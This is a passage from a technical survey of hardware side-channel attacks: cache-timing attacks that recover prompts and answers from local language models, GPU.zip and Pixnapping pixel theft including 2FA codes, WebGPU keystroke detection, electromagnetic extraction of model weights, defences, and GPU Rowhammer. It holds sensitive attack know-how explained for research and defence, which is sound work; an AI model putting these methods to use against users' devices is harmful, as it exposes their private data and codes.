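SLAC is a laboratory demonstration, and its biggest unsolved problem is timing. After the lookup, the rest of the network reads far more data than the SLC can hold (TinyLlama's weights alone take up about 2.2 GB), so the attacker has to measure the cache before the next layers overwrite the evidence. Xu and colleagues measured before and after each run of the lookup's GPU kernel, but they don't explain how a separate program would know when a victim's lookup begins and ends, or how it would fit in a 5-millisecond measurement before the next layers run.

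Noise also makes the attack harder. Even on an idle machine, background work such as updating the display displaced one to four cache lines in each set. The researchers removed most of this noise by measuring a lookup with no tokens and subtracting the result. They don't report tests alongside other demanding apps. In *EXAM*, open documents and static web pages had little effect on the simpler attack, but video calls and video playback made its measurements useless.

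All the SLAC experiments used the M1, which Apple introduced in 2020. Xu and colleagues expect the attack to work on the M1 Pro, M1 Max and M2 once an attacker works out those chips' indexing rules. They are less sure about the M3, which manages GPU memory differently, although the simpler attack worked on an M3 Pro. Both language models were also small and old by 2026 standards.

### Two attacks through CPU caches

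Two other attacks recover text from local models on PCs with Intel processors. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) describes one that also monitors the embedding table, but through the CPU's caches. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, September 2026) describes one that monitors the step that turns the model's output back into text.

| Attack | What the attacker observes | What the attacker needs | What it recovers |
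|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The GPU reading the embedding table | The same copy of the model, and the moment of the lookup | Keywords from a list, and most tokens of the answer |
| Gao and colleagues | The CPU reading the embedding table | Read access to the model file | Nearly the whole answer, and the prompt with more errors |
| Weiss and colleagues | The CPU turning token numbers into text | A place on the victim's CPU core, and permission to query the model | The topic and often much of the wording of the answer |

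Gao and colleagues used Flush+Reload, which is more precise than Prime+Probe but requires memory that the attacker and victim share. Most programs for running local models open the model file in a way that lets the operating system keep one copy in memory for all processes. The attacker removes a row of the embedding table from the cache, waits, and then times a read of that row. A fast read means the victim has used that row in the meantime. This identifies the exact token, whereas SLAC finds only a block of candidates.

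Across five models with up to 10 billion weights, the recovered answers differed from the originals by an average of 5.2% in edit distance, a measure of how many characters would have to change. Recovered prompts differed by 17.3%. The attacker used a second language model to put the prompt's tokens back in order, which became much harder as prompts got longer. For prompts of about 200 tokens, only about a third of the recovered text matched the original, although it usually kept the original meaning.

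The attack worked on nine of ten popular programs even when a graphics card did most of the calculation, because these programs still looked up tokens on the CPU. It failed on the tenth, Hugging Face's Transformers, which did the lookup on the card. SLAC shows that doing the lookup on the GPU does not protect prompts on an M1, where the effects of the GPU's lookups are visible from the CPU. A related attack, Adiletta and Sunar's *Spill The Beans* (2025), also used Flush+Reload on embedding tables, but according to Weiss and colleagues it needs an unusual CUDA memory setting.

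Weiss and colleagues targeted the token-to-text lookup instead of the embedding table. Every model produces token numbers, and the CPU has to look up the text for each one. Their attacker used Flush+Reload on the shared program code to detect when a lookup was about to happen, which solves the timing problem that SLAC leaves open. The attacker then used Prime+Probe on the core's smallest cache. That cache has only 64 sets, and a single measurement identified the right token less than 1% of the time, so the attacker trained a language model to translate whole sequences of measurements into text. Collecting enough training data took as few as 250 queries, or about six minutes.

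An AI judge counted 57 to 87% of complete answers to general questions as recovered. But its instructions allowed a match in topic or style, and some of its decisions were generous, such as accepting a sentence about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" as a recovery of one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. At most about 0.5% of the complete answers were exact matches. For the first 32 tokens of an answer, exact matches ranged from 2.6 to 18.4%, depending on the model and computer.

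In a test on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that runs locally, the judge accepted 30% of the openings, compared with 62% under controlled conditions.

### Defences and what they cost

**Cache partitioning** reserves parts of a cache so that one program can't displace another's data. Dividing the SLC between the CPU and GPU would block the CPU-only version of SLAC. It might not block the GPU-assisted version, in which the attacker's cache lines enter through the GPU and could land in the same part as the victim's. To block both, the partitions would have to separate programs as well as processors, leaving each with less cache. Intel offers partitioning on server processors, but Gao and colleagues say consumer processors usually lack it.

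*EXAM* tested a substitute, a program that keeps filling the SLC with meaningless data. The program hid the victim's activity from the simpler attack and slowed the computer by less than 5% on single-core tasks and less than 10% on multi-core tasks. Xu and colleagues did not test any defences against SLAC, so it is unclear whether the same program would hide activity in individual cache sets.

**Access-independent lookups** would remove the leak at its source. The model would read the whole embedding table for every token and keep only the row it needs, so every token would leave the same pattern. For TinyLlama this means reading 131 MB instead of 4 KB, which adds only about 6% to the roughly 2.2 GB of weights the model already reads for each token it writes. For GPT-2 Medium the increase is about 15%. These are rough estimates, since none of the three teams tested this defence, but they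 suggest that it may be practical.

**Coarser timers** make it harder to tell a fast read from a slow one. They do little against an app, which can make its own clock by having one thread count continuously, as the attacker in *EXAM* did. Web pages have fewer ways to do this, but the attack still worked in Safari, despite its one-millisecond timer. By counting how often it could read through its buffer in ten seconds, the page could tell black pixels from white with 84% accuracy, compared with 92% in Chrome. Coarser timers would probably hinder SLAC more, because it has to time thousands of separate reads and gets only one chance at each token of an answer.

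Giving each program a private copy of the model stops the usual form of Gao and colleagues' attack on Intel processors. In their tests, this made loading 17% slower and used about 32% more memory when several copies ran at once. Preventing two programs from sharing a CPU core stops Weiss and colleagues' attack, also on Intel processors, but they cite a performance loss of 25 to 35%.

Apple does not appear to have published a response to SLAC, and the paper doesn't mention reporting the problem to the company. Gao and colleagues say they reported their findings to the developers of the affected software, and Weiss and colleagues informed Hugging Face and the maintainers of llama.cpp.

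## Timing leaks open to ordinary apps and web pages

A GPU draws some images slightly faster than others, so a program that times the drawing can learn something about the image. Pixnapping, an attack that researchers from four US universities published in October 2025, uses this to let an Android app with no permissions read what other apps display. Web pages can run a related attack by using WebGPU to time the GPU's cache, which shows when someone types.

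### Why a black image draws faster than noise

Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues found that GPUs built into Intel and AMD processors compress images even when software hasn't requested it. They sent their study, *GPU.zip*, to chipmakers in March 2023. The compression is lossless, and programs can't detect it. It reduces the amount of data the GPU moves to and from main memory, but doesn't save memory space.

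Intel's eighth-generation chips compress pixels in blocks of 32, which take up 128 bytes uncompressed. For each colour, the GPU stores the lowest value in the block and each pixel's difference from it. If the red values run from 100 to 107, each pixel needs only 3 bits for red instead of 8. The compressed format has room for 14 bits per pixel, so an opaque block that needs 3 bits each for red, green and blue shrinks to 64 bytes. In random noise, each colour usually needs all 8 bits, or 24 per pixel, so the block stays at 128 bytes.

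To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues had four processors write and read a large image 20 times per frame.

| Processor | Memory traffic, black image | Memory traffic, noise | Drawing time, black image | Drawing time, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i7-8700 | 525 MB | 1,063 MB | 70.5 ms | 78.1 ms |
| Intel i5-1135G7 | 451 MB | 893 MB | 27.6 ms | 29.4 ms |
| Intel i7-12700K | 491 MB | 787 MB | 46.3 ms | 47.4 ms |
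| AMD Ryzen 7 4800U | 9 MB | 1,214 MB | 27.9 ms | 37.4 ms |

### Reading another website one pixel at a time

A web page can show another site inside a frame. The browser stops the page from reading the frame's contents but lets it apply visual effects to them. In 2013 Paul Stone, a security researcher, showed that one such effect ran at different speeds on black and white pixels, so a page could read the frame by timing the effect. Browser makers had to rewrite the effects repeatedly to make them do the same work for every colour, and *Pixel Thief*, by O'Connell, Aben Sour and colleagues, showed that the fixes were still not enough.

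Even a perfect rewrite can't prevent leaks from compression, because the timing difference arises in the hardware. In the GPU.zip attack, the page enlarges a single pixel of the frame to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, makes it fully black or fully white, and multiplies the result by random noise. A black pixel turns the whole image black, which compresses well, while a white pixel leaves the noise unchanged, which compresses poorly. The page repeats the multiplication in many layers to lengthen the delay, measures how long the frame takes to render, and moves on to the next pixel.

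The attack worked in Chrome on GPUs from Intel, AMD, Apple, Arm and NVIDIA, reading 0.2 to 6.2 pixels per second. Accuracy was above 90% on every device except a Google Pixel 6 phone, where it was 68.6%. Reading a username from Wikipedia took 30 minutes on the AMD machine and 215 minutes on an Intel one. The attack also requires the target site to allow other pages to frame it, and most sites that show sensitive content block this.

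### How Pixnapping reads other apps

Android apps have no equivalent way to refuse. Five of the seven Pixnapping researchers had worked on GPU.zip, and their new attack uses the phone's system for stacking windows instead of a frame. The victim must first install the malicious app (Goodin, 2025, *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones*). The app then works in three steps.

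It first sends an intent, a standard Android request to open a screen in another app. The target app opens and draws its contents, which puts the secret pixels into the phone's drawing pipeline.

Next, the malicious app places its own windows on top. Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability* describes one that is opaque except for a single transparent point over the pixel to be read. Another window blurs what lies beneath it, spreading that pixel's colour over a larger area. The colour affects how well the area compresses and therefore how long it takes to draw.

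Finally, the app times the frames to infer whether the pixel was white or another colour. It moves the transparent point, repeats the measurement and assembles the results into a picture. The app never receives the image itself, so it doesn't need Android's permission to record the screen.

The researchers recovered data from Gmail, Signal, Venmo and Google Maps, but slowly. According to Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil 'Pixnapping' Android Attack That Steals On‑Screen Data in Seconds*, larger areas leaked at about 0.6 to 2.1 pixels per second. A strip of text 500 pixels wide and 100 high has 50,000 pixels, so reading it all would take 7 to 23 hours. The security company Guardsquare likewise estimates several hours for a private conversation in its *Attack techniques overview*.

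Two-factor codes are a much better target. Google Authenticator shows a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds, always in the same place and typeface, so the attacker needs only enough pixels to tell the ten digits apart. A pixel in the centre, for example, is usually coloured in an 8 and blank in a 0. At 2.1 pixels per second, the attacker can read about 63 pixels in 30 seconds, or about ten per digit.

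The Pixnapping paper reports tests of an attack on 100 six-digit two-factor authentication (2FA) codes per phone. The attack recovered the full code in 73% of trials on the Pixel 6, 53% on the Pixel 7 and Pixel 9, and 29% on the Pixel 8. It took 14 seconds on average on the Pixel 6 and about 25 seconds on the others. On Samsung's Galaxy S25, measurements were too noisy for the attack to recover a code in time, according to iTnews' *"Pixnapping" vulnerability lets Android apps steal 2FA codes in 30 seconds*.

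### A patch, a bypass and a second patch

Google's September 2025 update limited the blurring an app can request. In a note on the change quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Google said that an app asking for "lots and lots of blurs" probably has no good reason to. Two days later the researchers had a workaround that involved changing the attack's timing. Google then described the first patch as partial and announced a second for December 2025. In October it told The Hacker News that it had seen no one using the attack outside the laboratory.

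The flaw, CVE-2025-48561, has a severity score of 5.5 out of 10. Google left unfixed a smaller leak that lets an app use the same technique to find out which other apps are on the phone.

Both patches change Android and leave the GPU's compression in place. According to InfoQ (2025), the researchers propose letting sensitive apps block other apps from layering windows over them, and restricting what an attacker can measure. Until Android offers that blocking option, developers of banking or authenticator apps can do little to protect them.

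### Why GPU makers keep the compression

Switching off compression everywhere would remove this leak, but Wang and colleagues consider that "likely unworkable". A phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels holds about 10 MB of image data. Redrawing it 120 times a second means writing more than 1.2 GB per second, not counting reads or the combining of overlapping windows. Moving data often uses more resources than calculating with it, and higher resolutions and frame rates keep adding to the load. On the AMD chip, noise took 34% longer to draw than black. Real images fall somewhere in between, but even part of that slowdown would be noticeable in a game.

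The alternatives also have drawbacks. A GPU could shrink every block by the same amount regardless of its contents, but it would have to discard detail, and the lost detail could add up over many drawing steps. On some Intel GPUs, software can avoid compression by storing an image in a different layout, but this depends on a quirk that the next chip or firmware update could remove.

Wang and colleagues instead want GPU makers to let software mark individual images that should not be compressed. An authenticator app could then protect its six-digit codes without slowing the rest of the screen. This seems the most sensible option, since secrets usually occupy a small part of the screen, but it needs support from the chip, the driver and the operating system. When the researchers reported GPU.zip in 2023, GPU makers largely declined to act. One considered the leak outside the threats it defends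 against, and another said software should deal with it.

### Timing the GPU's cache without a clock

*Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser* (Giner, Czerny and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack from a web page on a different part of the GPU, the L2 cache. All of a graphics card's compute units share this cache, and it holds data from every program that uses the card, including the browser and the desktop. A page that can tell a fast read from a slow one can therefore use Prime+Probe on other programs.

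WebGPU withholds precise clocks to prevent this, so the researchers used a counting thread as a timer, like the one in *EXAM*. A second GPU thread records the count before and after it reads data. On an NVIDIA RTX 3080, 98% of reads from the cache took no more than 95 counts, and 95% of reads from memory took at least 119.

On a GPU, threads in the same group may have to take turns, which would stop the count during the read, so the attack puts each thread in its own group. Each compute unit also has a private cache, so the counting thread's updates might not reach the thread doing the read. The attack avoids this by using atomic operations, which are designed for values shared between threads and go straight to the L2 cache. It doesn't use local memory, so clearing that memory, as WebGPU does, or even banning it entirely wouldn't prevent the attack.

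Using the timer, the page could distinguish cached from uncached data on all 11 graphics cards in the study, nine from NVIDIA and two from AMD. Prime+Probe also requires sorting addresses by cache set, which failed on both AMD cards and on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, whose 72 MB cache is far larger than those of the other cards. On the remaining eight cards, the page found between 51% and nearly 100% of the sets, in 2 to 14 minutes on average.

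### What a web page could learn

The attack with the widest reach detects typing. Each new character makes the computer redraw the text box, which displaces some of the data in the L2 cache. The attacking page repeatedly reads a buffer that fills about a third of the cache and records a keystroke when much of the buffer is no longer there. It ignores redraws caused by the blinking cursor, which occur at regular intervals.

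| Graphics card | Keystrokes detected, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 3060 Mobile | 98 | 1 |
| NVIDIA RTX 3080 | 96 | 8 |
| NVIDIA GTX 1650 | 99 | 42 |
| AMD RX 6900 XT | 99 | 490 |

On the RTX 4090, each measurement took more than 200 milliseconds, which is too slow to separate one keystroke from the next. The page can also detect only when someone pressed a key, not which key it was. Earlier research showed that the time between keystrokes can help an attacker guess a password, but Giner and colleagues didn't recover any passwords. In their tests, a script generated the keystrokes and nothing else on the screen was moving.

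A second attack recovered a complete AES encryption key in about six minutes, and succeeded in all 50 runs on each of two NVIDIA cards. The victim's program encrypted data on the GPU using lookup tables. The web page observed which parts of the tables each encryption did not use, and each unused part ruled out some possible keys. After about 9,500 encryptions, few enough keys remained to try them all. But the attacker must be able to see the encrypted output and request encryptions with keys and texts it chooses, and few people browse the web on a machine that offers such a service.

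In the third test, a program on the computer passed data to the web page through the cache at up to 10.9 KB per second. Malware with no network access of its own could use this channel, but it must already be running on the computer.

*WebGPU-SPY* (Ferguson, 2024) used a similar home-made timer on GPUs built into Intel processors to identify which of 100 popular websites someone was visiting, with 90% precision.

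### Browser makers' response

Giner and colleagues wanted browsers to ask permission before a page uses the GPU, as they do for the camera. The Chromium team, which develops the code behind Chrome, rejected the idea. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Shows Risks of Browsers Giving Websites Access to GPU*, the team had found that permission requests people don't understand interrupt them without making them safer. That objection is reasonable for a game or a map, where most people would simply agree, but weaker for a news article, where a request would arouse suspicion because the page has no obvious need for the GPU.

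AMD said it did not believe the researchers had demonstrated an exploit against its products, which fits the poor results on its cards. The researchers told SecurityWeek that Mozilla, NVIDIA and Chromium planned no action either. No browser maker appears to have announced a defence against the counting timer since then, and WebGPU has become more widely available. Firefox offered it only in a test version in 2024, but Mozilla switched it on for Windows users in July 2025, and Apple added it to Safari that September.

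A technical fix would be difficult. Browsers could remove or change atomic operations, but legitimate programs rely on them to coordinate their threads. Removing or changing them might not be enough anyway, because *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated GPU cache attacks that need no timer.

### Are the attacks worth a criminal's time?

Giner told SecurityWeek that the browser attacks are not "extremely strong". A commenter quoted in Security Boulevard's *#Pixnapping* (2025) argues more broadly that criminals have little use for complicated attacks when they can get company secrets by asking for them. Ordinary malware can also capture more than these attacks do. *Silent takeover* (November 2026), from the security company ESET, describes TZRat, Android malware that raises its own privileges and streams the victim's whole screen without asking for consent.

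The objection is convincing for messages and emails, which Pixnapping would need hours to read. It is less convincing for two-factor codes, because Pixnapping gets them without raising its privileges or asking for a permission that might alert the user. The thief still needs the victim's password and must use the code in what remains of its 30 seconds, plus any grace period the website allows.

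## Extracting models from the power use and emissions of edge chips

The attacks described so far run software alongside the victim's. Someone who owns or steals a device can also measure the chip's power use or emissions, usually to extract the model. A smart camera, for example, contains a network that the seller may have spent a great deal to train. If the model file is unprotected, the buyer can copy it. Measuring the chip becomes worthwhile when the file is encrypted and the attacker can't get the model through software.

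To extract a model, an attacker needs both its weights and its architecture, meaning the number, types and sizes of the network's layers. An attacker with only the architecture still has to train the network, so most of the value is in the weights, which are much harder to get. Of the three attacks below, TPUXtract recovers architectures, while BarraCUDA and Kraken recover weights and assume the attacker already knows the architecture.

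### Guessing a weight from the chip's signal

A chip draws a little current whenever a stored bit changes, and this current creates an electromagnetic field. An attacker can use a small probe and an oscilloscope to record the field's strength during one run of the network. Correlation power analysis uses many of these recordings, called traces, to find a secret number. Researchers began using power measurements to steal keys from smart cards in the 1990s, and the same analysis works on electromagnetic signals.

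Neural networks are vulnerable because a chip can't do a long calculation in one step. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, and the chip adds the products to a running sum one or a few at a time:

z(i+1) = w(i)·x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

Here x(i) is an input, w(i) is the weight for that input, and z(i) is the sum so far. The attacker knows the input and can calculate z(i) from the weights already recovered, so only w(i) is unknown. The attacker tries every possible value of w(i), predicts the signal each would produce, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the traces.

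These predictions require a leakage model, a rule that links the numbers in the chip to the signal's strength. The Hamming-weight model counts the ones in a binary number and suits data moving between parts of a chip. The Hamming-distance model counts the bits that change when a new number overwrites an old one in a register. If 7 (0111) overwrites 1 (0001), the Hamming weight of the new number is 3 and the Hamming distance between the two is 2.

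Suppose the running sum is 1, the secret weight is 1, 2 or 3, and the attacker runs the network on inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. The middle columns show how many bits would change for each guess.

| Input | If the weight is 1 | If the weight is 2 | If the weight is 3 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.64 | |

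The best guess is 2 because its correlation is closest to 1, which would be a perfect match. Real traces contain the signals of many other operations, so an attacker needs thousands or millions of traces. The attacker also has more values to try, 256 for an 8-bit weight and about 35,000 for a 16-bit floating-point weight between −5 and 5.

### Layer settings from Google's Edge TPU

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked the Edge TPU, a small Google accelerator that runs networks with 8-bit weights. They removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board, which carries the chip, and moved a probe over the chip in a 10-by-10 grid to find where the signal was strongest. The scan also revealed the chip's 500 MHz clock frequency, which Google had not published. A pattern detector then started the oscilloscope at the right moment in each run.

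The signal depends on what a layer does. For example, a layer with 32 filters (small grids of weights that the chip slides over an image) produces a different trace from one with 8. The attacker first records a trace of the victim's network, then loads about 5,500 single-layer test networks onto the chip, one for each possible combination of layer type and settings, and records one trace of each. The closest match gives the settings of the victim's first layer. The attacker then builds test networks with that first layer and every possible second layer, and continues layer by layer until the victim's trace ends.

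Earlier attacks trained a classifier in advance to recognise layers. This becomes impractical when each layer has many possible settings, because a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. The classifier would have to distinguish 5,500 cases for the first layer but about 30 million (5,500 × 5,500) for the first two.

TPUXtract recovered the settings of 18 networks of 28 to 242 layers, with an average accuracy of 99.91%. The errors were small, such as reporting 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours, so the smallest network took about 3.5 days and the largest about a month.

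In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of several earlier layers, and the traces often didn't show which ones. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly, so the accuracy figure doesn't reflect this difficulty. The attacker must also be able to load other models onto the device, which a locked product may not allow.

The Edge TPU's emissions can expose users as well as model owners. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an attack on the chip that recovers the network's inputs. On edge devices, these can include medical images and biometric data.

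### Weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards

NVIDIA's Jetson boards are small computers with a GPU, used in robots and cameras. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used emissions and timing to tell network architectures apart on such a GPU. According to Kurian and colleagues, that method can't identify an architecture the attacker has not prepared for.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the heat sinks, placed a probe between capacitors near the chip, and recorded 10 billion samples per second. They also had to work out the order in which NVIDIA's software adds up the products of weights and inputs, and when in the trace each weight leaks. An attacker can learn this on a second board of the same type, loaded with a network whose weights are known.

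Recording the traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. Aligning them took another day or two, because the GPU doesn't do each step at exactly the same moment in every run. Extracting each weight then took five or six minutes. The target, EfficientNet-B0, is an image-recognition network with millions of weights. At six minutes each, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one computer, although many computers could share the work.

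The Orin Nano has a further obstacle after the first layer because it adds four products to the running sum at once. The attacker has to guess four 8-bit weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. If three of the four inputs are zero, only one weight affects the sum and the attacker has just 256 values to try. The attacker can easily arrange this in the first layer, but the inputs to later layers are harder to control because they are the outputs of earlier ones.

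NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended following guidelines to prevent physical access. This doesn't help a company that sells its devices to the public.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improves on the BarraCUDA attack in two ways. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and several threads in a warp multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same time. BarraCUDA predicted the signal of one thread and treated the rest as noise, whereas Kraken adds up the predictions for all the results in the warp that depend on the same weight. Kraken also uses a higher-order attack, which combines several points in time from the same trace. This works because a network uses the same filter at many places in an image, so each weight leaks more than once per run.

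Kraken also targeted Tensor Cores, the parts of NVIDIA GPUs that specialise in multiplying matrices and that most large networks run on. BarraCUDA had attacked only the general-purpose cores.

| | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Orin Nano | Kraken, Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of weight | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
| Target | First two layers of EfficientNet-B0 | First layer of EfficientNet-B0 | First layer of a two-layer network |
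| Values recovered | 9,564 | 316 | 288, the whole layer |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both) |

BarraCUDA needed "millions" of traces on the Jetson Nano, and *Kraken* contrasts its own result with that figure. On the Orin Nano, however, the two attacks needed similar numbers of traces on average, although Kraken's target was noisier. The clearest gain comes from the higher-order attack, in which Horvath and colleagues combined three statistical moments and identified one weight after just over 10,000 traces.

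### Measuring from a metre away

A probe directly above a chip is conspicuous, and removing the heat sink from a powerful graphics card can make it overheat. *Kraken* therefore also tests an antenna and a radio receiver, which require no changes to the card. The target was an NVIDIA RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta. The antenna was either 25 cm from the card, or 100 cm away and behind glass.

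The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated. Recovering weights was much harder. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and was trying to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. In three tests from a metre away, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth after 2 million traces. This shows that weights affect the signal at that distance, but the researchers say exploiting this is not yet practical.

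An attacker might not need to extract every weight. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker can download the open model and would have to extract only the extra weights. Language models are still difficult targets, because their layers get their inputs from the embedding table, so the attacker can't set chosen inputs to zero.

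### Why weights are harder to extract than keys

All these attacks on weights stop after one or two layers. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on both BarraCUDA and Kraken, asked in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* whether the method could recover a complete trained network. They simulated an ideal attacker whose measurements match the leakage model exactly, without noise, so any remaining difficulty had to come from the network itself.

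| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image-recognition network | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

For comparison, the same kind of attack recovers a full AES key from fewer than ten traces. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so they differ mainly in depth. In VGG-11, recovering the second layer took about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time and cost more than $5,000.

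The first reason is **floating-point rounding**. A 16-bit floating-point number has only about three significant decimal digits, so the gaps between representable numbers grow with their size. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.0078. Suppose the running sum is 8 and the next input is 0.01. A weight of 0.30 adds 0.0030 and a weight of 0.35 adds 0.0035, but both sums round back to 8. The predicted signal is the same for both weights, so an attacker can't use this trace to distinguish them.

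Weights with similar values become harder to tell apart as the sum grows. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with whichever of its two closest neighbours was harder to distinguish from it. The two gave the same result about half the time for the second weight in a sum, and almost always for the last weights in long sums. AES does not have this problem because its designers made sure that a small change to the key has a large effect on the result.

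The second reason is that the inputs to deep layers take **fewer distinct values**. The attacker learns about a weight by seeing how the signal changes with different inputs. A network that recognises animals gradually discards the differences between photographs of cats until only the label "cat" remains. Many networks also use a step called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If a weight's input is always zero, its product is always zero too, and no number of traces can reveal the weight.

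Earlier work partly hid this problem by using networks with random weights, which are poor stand-ins for trained ones. In the simulation, values in one such network grew too large for the 16-bit format after a few layers, and in another they shrank towards zero. In both, extraction failed completely in the deeper layers. Trained networks were easier to extract, especially when the attacker used real photographs as inputs instead of random noise. For each weight in VGG-11, the attacker also had to choose the place in the image where that weight's inputs varied most.

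### An approximate copy is much easier to get

A copied network can work just as well as the original even if its weights are slightly wrong, whereas an AES key with one wrong bit is useless. With 5,000 traces, the simulated attacker's copy of the eight-layer network matched the original's accuracy of about 84%. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

Rounding hides small differences between weights, but it also helps the thief by removing the effects of small errors. ReLU removes more by turning all negative values, correct or not, into zero. The approximate copies worked as well as the original for designing adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. A thief who recovers only the first few layers can keep them and train the rest with less data than training from scratch takes.

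These results assume no noise. Even a little noise raised the number of traces needed about a hundredfold. To find a realistic level, Qaiss and colleagues adjusted the noise until their simulation reproduced BarraCUDA's results. They then simulated 12.24 million traces of a trained EfficientNet-B0 and recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.7% of the second's. BarraCUDA had done better partly because it used the true values of earlier weights when attacking each new one. A real attacker has only guesses for the earlier weights, and a wrong guess can cause errors in later ones.

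This is strong evidence that current methods can't copy a whole floating-point network, but weaker evidence for 8-bit networks like those on the Edge TPU. Adding integers doesn't involve rounding, so the first problem should mostly disappear, although data would still become less varied in deep layers. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer networks to future work.

### Masking, shuffling and swapping weights

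**Shuffling** randomises the order of the multiplications in each run. If a chip can process nine weights in any order, a given moment in the trace corresponds to the target weight in only about one run in nine, and the other runs add noise. **Masking** splits a number into random parts and calculates with each part separately. The chip might store 7 as 12 and −5 in one run and as 3 and 4 in the next, so neither part alone reveals the 7. The extra calculations take time, and Horvath and colleagues warn that the slowdown may be unacceptable in real-time systems. Masking isn't a complete defence either, since cryptographers originally developed higher-order attacks to defeat it.

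Neither shuffling nor masking suits an accelerator already on the market. Shuffling relies on the chip doing its multiplications one after another, but accelerators do many at once. Efficiently masking a whole network requires special circuits. The Edge TPU can't even carry out an "if" instruction, which would let it choose between two sets of weights.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, get around this by having the developer train several versions of each layer that have different weights but do the same job. The device picks a version at random in each run. To choose the second of three versions without an "if" statement, the chip multiplies the versions by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. In convolutional layers, it has to calculate the output of every version before discarding all but one.

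| Protected network | Versions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Running time | Model size | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit recogniser | 2 | +0.6 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Small digit recogniser | 8 | −0.5 | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| Small image recogniser | 2 | −0.5 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | −0.3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | 2.7 times |

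Kurian and colleagues measured the benefit with a standard statistical test that compares traces recorded with a fixed input to traces recorded with random inputs. A score above 4.5 indicates a leak. With two versions, the score of the digit recogniser's second layer fell from 312 to 101, still far above the threshold. With eight versions trained to be as different as possible, most of that layer's trace fell below 4.5. But this test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, and scores for a real leak rise with the number of traces, so an attacker who records more traces might still find one.

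The first layer improved much less, from 155 to 152 with two versions. The researchers attribute this to the inputs, which also affect the signal and which the defence doesn't hide. The test measures whether a signal depends on the data, not whether an attacker can recover weights from it, so the number of extra traces an attacker would need is still unknown.

Metal shielding is simpler and should prevent an antenna across the room from picking up the chip's emissions, but it offers little protection against someone who can open the device and remove the shielding.

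## Flipping bits in GPU memory to take control of the machine

Unlike the attacks described so far, which only read data, Rowhammer changes it. Rapidly reading a few memory locations flips bits in neighbouring ones, which may belong to another program. In 2025 researchers used this on an NVIDIA GPU to ruin a neural network's answers. By August 2026 an ordinary user could use Rowhammer to take full control of a computer, despite the protection NVIDIA had recommended. The attacker needs a card with vulnerable memory and permission to run GPU kernels through CUDA, but not physical access.

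### How reading one row changes another

Main memory and GPU memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read even one byte, the chip has to activate the whole row, which means copying it into a buffer that all the bank's rows share.

Charge leaks out of the cells, so the memory controller has to refresh them. In GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, the controller sends a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds. Each command restores some of the rows, and all of them are restored within 32 milliseconds, or about 16,800 commands.

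Each activation makes neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster, which is harmless in normal use. But if a program activates one row (the aggressor) many thousands of times before the next refresh, a weak cell in a neighbouring row (the victim) can lose enough charge to flip its bit. Newer memory tends to need fewer activations. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites about 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of main memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. For GDDR6, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured minimums of 12,300 to 15,800 on four cards.

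Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR). The memory chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, about 16 in the GDDR6 chips that researchers have studied. Attackers therefore also activate decoy rows to fill the tracker, so that it misses the aggressor.

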